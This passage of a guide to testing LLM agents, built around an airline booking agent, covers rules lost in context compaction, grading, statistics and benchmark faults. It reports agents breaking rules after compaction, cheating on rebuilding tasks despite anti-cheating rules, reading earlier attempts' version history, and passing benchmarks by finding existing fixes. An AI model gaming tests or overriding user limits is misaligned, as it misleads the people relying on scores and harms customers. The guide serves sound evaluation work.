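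In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the case with a smaller open-weight model. Before compaction, the agent never deleted anything without approval. Afterwards, it did in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the user's condition.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do something that broke it. No model broke the rule while the full history was in the context. After the history was compacted into a summary, they broke it 30% of the time. Chen confirmed that the missing rule was the cause by editing one model's summaries by hand. Deleting the rule led to violations in 60% of cases, and putting it back reduced them to zero.

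Summaries omit some kinds of instructions much more often than others. Salle and colleagues examined 269 instructions from real coding sessions and found that the next summary dropped 6% of those about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that a model writing a summary includes what it needs to continue. That would include a requested feature, which is part of the remaining work, but not a ban that hasn't come up yet, since it has left no trace in the work so far and the agent can continue without it. Asking the model to include constraints in the summary isn't enough, since the prompt in their experiments did so explicitly.

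In those experiments, the program-rebuilding tasks had three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of them, and the tenth omitted 1.93. If every summary had lost the same share of the remaining rules as the first, almost none would have survived ten. The loss was probably slower because the models differed. Summaries by Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The lost rules don't explain the cheating in these runs, because it began before the first compaction.

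Estimates of how many instructions survive vary widely. The survival rate was 81% in the real coding sessions but only 17% in Wang and colleagues' main tests, which mostly used small models and placed a single instruction at the start of about 100,000 tokens of largely unrelated text. Strict wording and repetition helped only somewhat in those tests. With one summarizer, calling an instruction an important constraint raised its survival rate from 24% to 38%.

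### Keeping rules outside the summary

A rule that the scaffold adds to every request doesn't depend on the summary. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system prompt, but it raised the violation rate by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message. Inserting the rule again after each compaction also reduced violations to zero and added about 47 tokens.

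This protects the airline's own rules, which it knows in advance, but not the customer's request to leave the return flight alone. To preserve such requests, Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and copy any lasting instruction to a separate list, which the scaffold attached to every summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the instructions. Compliance rose from about 54%, little better than chance on their two-choice questions, to between 93% and 96%. The list also needs a way to remove entries, or the agent will keep refusing to change the return flight after the customer's boss has agreed.

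An agent doesn't always follow a rule, even when the rule survives compaction. When Wang and colleagues restated the condition right after compaction in the inbox test, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 of 100 sessions. For the airline, it would be safer to give the agent a tool that places a hold on a booking, and to have `confirm_change` return an error until the customer lifts the hold. The model still has to recognise the customer's sentence as a request for a hold, but it does so when the sentence has just arrived, and no later summary can remove the hold.

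### Context anxiety

Anthropic also used to reset the context to counter what it called "context anxiety", Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up long tasks early when it was close to its context limit. Opus 4.5 no longer did this, so Anthropic came to see the resets as unnecessary and dropped them.

A leftover reset can cause failures as well as waste effort. Suppose early wrap-up spoils 15% of long runs, and a handover note omits something essential in 5%. For the first model, the resets reduce the failure rate from 15% to 5%. For a model that doesn't wrap up early, they raise it from zero to 5%, and the failures look like ordinary forgetfulness, so nobody would suspect the resets. The airline would find out only by running the new model on the same tasks without the resets.

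The hold on the return booking, by contrast, makes up for a gap in what the agent receives, and even a better model can't follow an instruction that is no longer in its context. Newer models may leave fewer such gaps when they write the summaries themselves, as Opus 4.6 did, but a hold takes so little effort to keep that the airline has no reason to remove it.

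## How to test an agent for reliability

To decide whether to keep a context reset, a reviewer or a prescribed step, the airline needs repeatable tests of how the agent performs without it. The airline writes tasks whose end state software can check, runs each one several times from a clean start, grades the results and reads some of the trajectories. It then changes one thing and runs every task again. Most of the difficulty is in getting the details right, because a faulty test produces a number that looks as precise as one from a sound test.

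### Writing the tasks

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. A task is good enough if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a run. One of the airline's tasks could look like this:

```text
Start     K7QX2M: two passengers, economy, Friday 9:10, one card on file.
          The 18:40 has five free seats.
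Customer  Wants the 18:40. Knows the booking code but not the fare class.
          Agrees to a total of up to $100.
Pass if   Both passengers are on the 18:40.
          There is exactly one charge, for $90.
          No other record has changed.
          The last message gives the new flight and the amount.
```

The third condition follows *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which recommends also checking records the agent should have left alone. The agent must also be able to work out every condition from what it receives. For example, Anthropic found Terminal-Bench tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, though the tests looked for it in one particular place.

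The airline also needs to test the opposite case, in which the same customer has a basic economy ticket and the agent should refuse the change. If every task allows the change, an agent that changes every ticket may score best.

Two simple checks catch many faulty tasks. A script that makes the correct tool calls should pass, and an agent that does nothing should fail. Zhu and colleagues found that τ-bench failed the second check. In 38% of its airline tasks, the agent was supposed to refuse the request, and a run passed if the database stayed the same. An agent that returned empty replies therefore scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. If the agent is supposed to refuse to change a ticket, the test can avoid this problem by also requiring the agent's last message to say that the ticket can't be changed.

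Each run should start from a fresh copy of the records. If an earlier run has left the booking on the 18:40, the next agent can pass without doing anything. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by reading the version history from earlier attempts.

### Three ways to grade a run

| Grader | Airline example | What it can wrongly pass | What it can wrongly fail |
|---|---|---|---|
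| End state | Compare bookings and charges with the expected records | A run that skipped the identity check | A valid result that the author didn't expect |
| Trajectory | Require the customer's yes before the charge | The right steps with the wrong flight | A different but valid route |
| Model judge | Ask a model whether the last message explains the fee | A fluent message that is wrong | A correct message in an unusual style |

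Checking the end state is the best default, though it depends on the test writer having thought of every acceptable result. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result. Anthropic treats this as a fault in the test, but an airline might well count it as a failure.

Like Microsoft, Anthropic finds grading a fixed sequence of tool calls too rigid, but partial credit helps locate a problem. An agent that finds the booking and gets a quote but never confirms the change is closer to working than one that fails at the lookup. Both runs count as failures in the headline score because the customer is still booked on the 9:10.

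A model judge can grade qualities that code can't, such as whether a refusal was polite. Anthropic recommends comparing its verdicts with those of human experts, using a separate judge for each quality, and letting the judge answer "Unknown". Even a fairly good judge measures rare failures poorly. If an agent fails 2% of its runs, and the judge rejects 3% of the good runs and accepts 10% of the bad ones, the measured failure rate is 4.7%, and most of the reported failures are false alarms.

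If $a$ is the share of good runs that the judge fails, $b$ the share of bad runs that it passes, and $m$ the failure rate it reports, the true rate is

$$f = \frac{m-a}{1-a-b}.$$

This correction recovers the 2%, but only if the airline knows $a$ accurately. If staff check 100 good runs and find that the judge wrongly marked three as failures, the true value of $a$ could be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, which makes the correction useless here. So code should check for wrong charges, and the judge can check the tone.

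### Reading the trajectories

A low score can come from a faulty grader. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With the faults fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%. According to Anthropic, when a frontier model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken.

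Transcripts are worth reading when scores are high, too. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an Anthropic engineer who was about to report a large gain by a newer model. The transcripts showed that the newer model limited the number of rows in its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the test software. Much of the gain disappeared once he fixed the defect.

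### How many tasks and how many runs

Suppose the agent passes 70 of 100 tasks, each run once. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample of all the requests that could come in. The standard error of a success rate $s$ on $n$ tasks is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{100}} = 4.6\%,$$

and the 95% interval is 1.96 times that on either side, or about ±9 points. The true rate could plausibly be 61% or 79%. With 30 tasks the interval is ±16 points, so a first small suite can detect only large effects. Anthropic's argument for starting small is that early changes usually have large effects.

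Running each task ten times gives 1,000 results, but they aren't 1,000 independent tasks. If $V$ is the variance of the success rate from task to task and $W$ is the average variance between runs of the same task, then $K$ runs of each task give a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{V + W/K}{n}}.$$

The two agents from the section on reliability are the extreme cases. Agent A always passes the same 70% of tasks, so all its variance is in $V$. Agent B has a 70% chance on every task, so all its variance is in $W$.

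| 95% interval on 100 tasks | One run each | Ten runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | ±9.0 points | ±9.0 points |
| Agent B | ±9.0 points | ±2.8 points |

An airline that treated the 1,000 runs as independent would report a margin of error of ±2.8 points for both agents, which is far too small for agent A. A real agent falls somewhere between the two.

Five rewordings of one request aren't five independent tasks, and treating them as independent can make the standard error too small. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples each question together with all its paraphrases to account for the same problem. It also cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60%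 too small.

The airline should test its agent at the temperature it will use, because setting the temperature to zero may not reduce the noise and can change how well the agent performs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* with 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. Each configuration attempted all 500 tasks ten times, and its highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. At temperature zero, the scores varied about as much, and one model's average in one scaffold fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

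Detecting rare failures takes far more runs. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent runs without a failure, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So 300 clean runs show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1%, and in general $n$ clean runs give a bound of about $3/n$. Supporting the airline's limit of one wrong charge in 7,000 requests would take about 21,000 clean runs, which would cost about $10,500 at 50 cents each. The runs would have to cover different, realistic requests, because 300 clean runs of one task are almost no evidence of reliability on others.

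### Comparing two prompts

If the airline runs an old and a new prompt on the same 100 tasks, it can compare them task by task. Suppose the old prompt passes 70 tasks and the new one passes 78. If the airline treats these as two separate scores, the difference is 8 ± 12 points, which could easily be chance.

| | New prompt passes | New prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt passes | 68 | 2 |
| Old prompt fails | 10 | 20 |

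The 88 tasks with the same result under both prompts don't favour either one. With $g$ tasks gained and $l$ lost, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{g+l-\frac{(g-l)^2}{n}}.$$

This gives 3.4 points, so the difference is 8 ± 6.6 points, and the new prompt is probably better. If it had gained 24 tasks and lost 16, the difference would still be 8 points, but the interval would again be about ±12.

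Repeated runs help more when comparing two agents than when scoring one, because much of the variation in task difficulty cancels out when both attempt the same tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with a 164-question coding test. Two typical models must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable when only their separate scores are compared. Comparing them question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

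Small gains are still expensive to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that finding a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Those numbers cover only the noise between runs on the same 500 tasks. For a new sample of tasks, Miller's assumptions imply that an airline with 198 tasks could reliably detect a difference of about 13 points with one run each and 7 with ten. To detect 3 points, it would need over 700 tasks even without any noise between runs. (Miller's own figure is 969, but he subtracts too little for the correlation between the two systems.)

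Before trusting any such comparison, the airline should run the old prompt in two separate sets of tests and compare the results. A clear difference would mean that something other than the prompt had changed, such as leftover records or a slower server.

### Stress tests

Customers will word their requests differently from the task's author, and the booking system will sometimes fail to respond. A stress test deliberately changes one of these conditions but keeps the correct end state the same, so the same check can be used to grade the new version.

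| What the tester changes | Airline version | The run passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The customer writes "6:40 pm" and complains about a lost bag | The end state is the same |
| Field names or order | The quote lists `amount_due` first instead of `total` last | The end state is the same |
| Timeout before payment | `confirm_change` times out and nothing happens | There is one charge after the retry |
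| Timeout after payment | The same error appears, but the charge went through | There is still only one charge |
| Malformed reply | The list of flights breaks off halfway | The agent asks again or reports the problem |

The agent receives the same message in both timeout tests, so a suite with only the first would pass a scaffold that charges customers twice.

Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, ran such tests on two agents, Codex with GPT-5-mini and OpenHands with Kimi K2. Rewording the instructions, translating them into another language and back, and adding irrelevant text mostly did not change the pass-or-fail results. Changes to the environment hurt performance more. When the agents had to fetch a bug report from an issue tracker instead of finding it in the prompt, the OpenHands agent's accuracy fell to about 25%. On a function-calling test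 that required XML instead of JSON, its accuracy fell to 0.1% because the model wrote XML with mismatched tags.

An XML failure like this is easy to find and avoid, but testing only in JSON would not have revealed it. With only two agents, the study can't show how common such failures are. Its significance test also uses perfect consistency as the null hypothesis, which a single disagreement refutes. The airline should instead run each stressed task and its unchanged version the same number of times and compare the results.

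### ReliabilityBench

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines repeated runs, reworded tasks and tool faults in one test. It defines reliability as $R(k, \varepsilon, \lambda)$, the probability that all $k$ runs of a task succeed when the rewording has strength $\varepsilon$ and the tools fail at a rate set by $\lambda$. A wrapper around the tools produces the faults, such as timeouts, rate-limit errors, partial replies and renamed fields.

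The experiment used 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. It tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each in a ReAct scaffold and in Reflexion, which adds a step where the agent reflects on its failures. Each agent attempted every task twice under each of six conditions, which combined three levels of rewording with faults either off or in roughly 15% to 20% of tool calls. That made 960 runs, and another 320 tested different kinds of fault.

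Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the strongest rewording. GPT-4o did about as well and cost 82 times as much. When faults were injected, the success rate was 98.75% with only timeouts, 97.5% with partial replies, 96.25% with a mixture of faults, and 93.75% with rate limits.

The fault results are too close to rank. Each percentage comes from 80 runs, so rate limits caused five failures and the mixture of faults caused three. Gupta suggests that a variety of faults may help agents adapt, but a difference of two runs is too small to support that. Rewording had a larger effect, with 14 extra failures in 160 runs. However, each of the 20 tasks was run eight times, so as few as two tasks could account for all 14.

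Gupta also says that single-run scores overstate reliability by 20% to 40%, and advises expecting 70% to 80% in live use from an agent that scores 90%. The published results don't support either claim. Both models are old, and two repeats are too few to measure consistency. The design is worth copying with more tasks, but the airline shouldn't use the percentages to predict how its own agent will perform.

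### Removal tests

OpenAI recommends checking which parts of a prompt still help by starting with a prompt and tools that work, removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and rerunning the same tests. The airline could remove the sample replies, then restore them and remove the prescribed order of lookups.

As with Anthropic's shortened prompt, a change can have an effect even if the test finds no significant difference. Suppose the airline removes the sample replies and tests the agent on 200 tasks. The agent fails three tasks it used to pass and passes two it used to fail. Its success rate changes by −0.5 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to +1.7. So the removal may be harmless, or it may cause 27 more failures a day if the airline handles 1,000 requests a day. The airline should decide before the test how large a loss it would accept, and delete the sample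 replies only if even the worst end of the interval is better than that.

A removal test also can't detect the effect of an instruction that no task exercises. Deleting the rule about pets will look harmless if no customer in the suite has a pet. Two instructions can also be redundant, so that removing either one changes nothing but removing both causes failures. The airline should therefore test the final shortened prompt as a whole. If it tests 20 groups of instructions at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect about one false positive even if none of the groups matters.

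### Faults in well-known tests

Experts have missed faults in widely used tests. Experienced engineers, 93 in all, vetted the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, yet *UTBoost* (2025) found that 26 of the 500 had tests too weak to catch a wrong fix. Zhu and colleagues report that such weaknesses made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard rankings wrong.

OpenAI later recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but then withdrew the recommendation after an audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's report on the audit, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the prompt never mentions, so they fail correct work, and others check so little of the feature that incomplete work passes. The best models had reached 80.3% on the 731 public tasks. If 30% of those are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken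 ones.

Agents can also pass a test by finding the answers or learning how the scoring works. Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% after Cursor blocked access to existing fixes.

The computers that run a test affect the score too. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model and scaffold under six settings for memory and processor limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Raising the limits to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes and hardly changed the score. Raising them further made the test easier, because agents could succeed with methods that need a lot of memory. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 percentage points unless the setups match.

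For the airline, this means giving the test booking system the same response times and request limits as the live one. The airline should also separately record and repeat any run ruined by the test setup, such as one ended by a provider's filter. It has to define these cases before seeing the scores, or it may start excusing ordinary failures. A run that fails because of a payment timeout should still count if the live payment service also times out.

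### What only live use shows

Tests cover only the requests their writers anticipated, so the airline could also try the agent on real ones. The agent could first propose changes for staff to carry out, and later handle a small share of requests itself.

A staged release limits damage mainly because the airline learns of failures late. Suppose 1% of requests end in a wrong charge, and customers notice two weeks later on their card statements. If the agent handles all 1,000 daily requests, it will have made 140 wrong charges by then, at a cost of $21,000. If it handles ten a day, it will have made an expected 1.4 wrong charges, at a cost of $210. But from 140 requests without a complaint, the airline could conclude only that the rate is probably below about 2%, so it should raise the agent's share of requests in steps and allow time for complaints to arrive after each one.

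In live use there is no answer key, but the airline can still have code compare every charge with the fare rules and count the customers who write again within a day. According to Anthropic, complaints are sparse and skew towards severe problems. Staff should therefore also read a random sample of runs every week, including ones that seem to have gone well.

The logs should contain each full trajectory, the versions of the model, prompt and tools, and the records as they stood at the start. Without those records, the airline can't reproduce a failure after the fares have changed. LangChain's *How we build evals for Deep Agents* describes treating every error in the company's daily use of its agents as a chance to write a test. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes a system at Descript, a video-editing company, that replays real users' projects and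 reports quality, cost and errors less than six hours after a model change.

A conversation is harder to replay than a video project, because the recorded customer answered the old agent's questions. If the new agent asks something else, the recording contains no answer. The airline can use a simulated customer who knows what the real one knew, or it can restore the context to just before the mistake and run only the next step 50 times. Testing the single step is cheaper and shows how often the agent makes that mistake, but not whether it would recover.

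These replayed failures are harder than the average request, so the airline can't use them to estimate how often the agent will succeed in live use. For that, it needs a second set drawn at random from real requests.

Each time the airline changes the agent's model, it should run the old and new models on the same tasks, including the stress tests, and then repeat the removal tests. OpenAI suggests keeping the current reasoning setting as a baseline and also trying one level lower. The airline should keep using the same models to play the customer and judge the replies, because changing them could also change the results.

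An old test suite can also become too easy. Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests used single requests and didn't measure the model's gains on longer tasks. If both of the airline's models pass every test, the suite can still detect new faults, but the airline needs harder tasks, such as group bookings, to tell which model is better.
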